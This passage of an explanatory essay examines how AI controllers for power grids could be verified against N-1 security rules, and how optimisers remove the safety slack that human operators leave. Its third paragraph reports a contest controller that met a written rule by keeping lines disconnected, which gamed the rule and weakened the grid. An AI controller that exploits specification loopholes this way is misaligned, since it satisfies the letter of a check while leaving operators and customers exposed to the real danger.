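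PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within network limits, and a finding that AI data centres could help steady grid frequency by adjusting their power use. The list doesn't include a proof that a controller meets a security rule. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) built, with transmission operators' help, a public benchmark for cooperating controllers.

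### Whether an optimiser uses up the slack

On a windy evening, a human operator might hold the two-area grid's imports at 380 MW instead of the 400 MW that a cost-minimising controller would choose. This costs $800 an hour, and the operator might not be able to name a rule that requires it. If the written rules omit a danger, that 20 MW margin may be the only protection against it. Filters that make the smallest possible correction also leave no margin, because they move each corrected action only as far as the limit.

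One controller in the 2026 contest exploited a written rule that cancels an attack in a region if any of the lines open to attack there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues programmed it to keep one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 trial weeks, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. The designers found this trick themselves, and they point out that a more flexible attacker could take advantage of the disconnected lines. The trick would be absurd on a real grid, because disconnecting one of the three lines to area B would protect that line from overload but halve the imports that N-1 allows.

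The slack that human operators leave is harder to quantify. Most of AEMO's reclassifications required no change in which generators ran, and both corridors into San Diego were well below their limits before the 2011 blackout, but neither case shows that operators left slack on purpose. Market software already minimises cost within its limits, so an AI controller would remove only the slack that people add outside the software, such as cautious flow limits and extra generators for voltage support. A grid company could measure this slack on its own network by recording how often, and by how much, its operators hold flows below what the software proposes.

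One obvious solution is to write the margins into the specification. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) calculates how far a network can exceed a limit in the worst case, then tightens the limit used in training to compensate. If a controller for the two-area grid could overload a line by at most 5 MW, training it to a limit of 195 MW would keep the real flow within 200 MW. Imports would fall to 390 MW, which would cost $400 an hour. The contest controller is similarly meant to keep lines below 95% of their limits. Margins also make proofs easier. In the interval example, ten pieces are enough to prove that imports never exceed 410 MW, but no number of pieces would prove a limit of exactly 400 MW.

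A written margin also lets a regulator see what it costs and argue about its size. But it protects only the quantity it applies to. For instance, a wider voltage margin wouldn't reveal that generators were running out of reactive power while the voltage was still normal.

### If proofs become cheap

In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics and computer science. If the same ability becomes cheap for engineers, it should help them check grid controllers. A stronger verifier might show that the 793-bus network's worst voltage violation is close to 0.05 times nominal instead of 0.35. It might also find the easily checked certificates that ARIA's revised thesis proposes. It could not show that the 118-bus network stays within its line limits, because that network overloads a line by 511 MW for some loads.

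If proofs took little effort, engineers could also prove a controller safe again after each retraining or whenever a line goes out for maintenance. This would ease some of the limits on what a proof covers.

They could also use the verifier to look for holes in the specification, by searching for a dispatch that passes N-1 but collapses in a more detailed model. On the two-area grid with very long lines, this search could find the voltage collapse that the thermal limits miss. Making proofs easier to produce would therefore also make part of the specification easier to write.

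The search can only find dangers that the detailed model contains. It would not have found the Croatian busbar coupler in 2021, because the operator's model did not include it. People must also decide whether a fallen tower belongs on the contingency list, and how many customers an operator may disconnect to save the rest. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work will consist of making such decisions and checking the model against the real grid. None of these studies yet proves that a learned controller satisfies N-1 under the full AC equations, even on a small grid.
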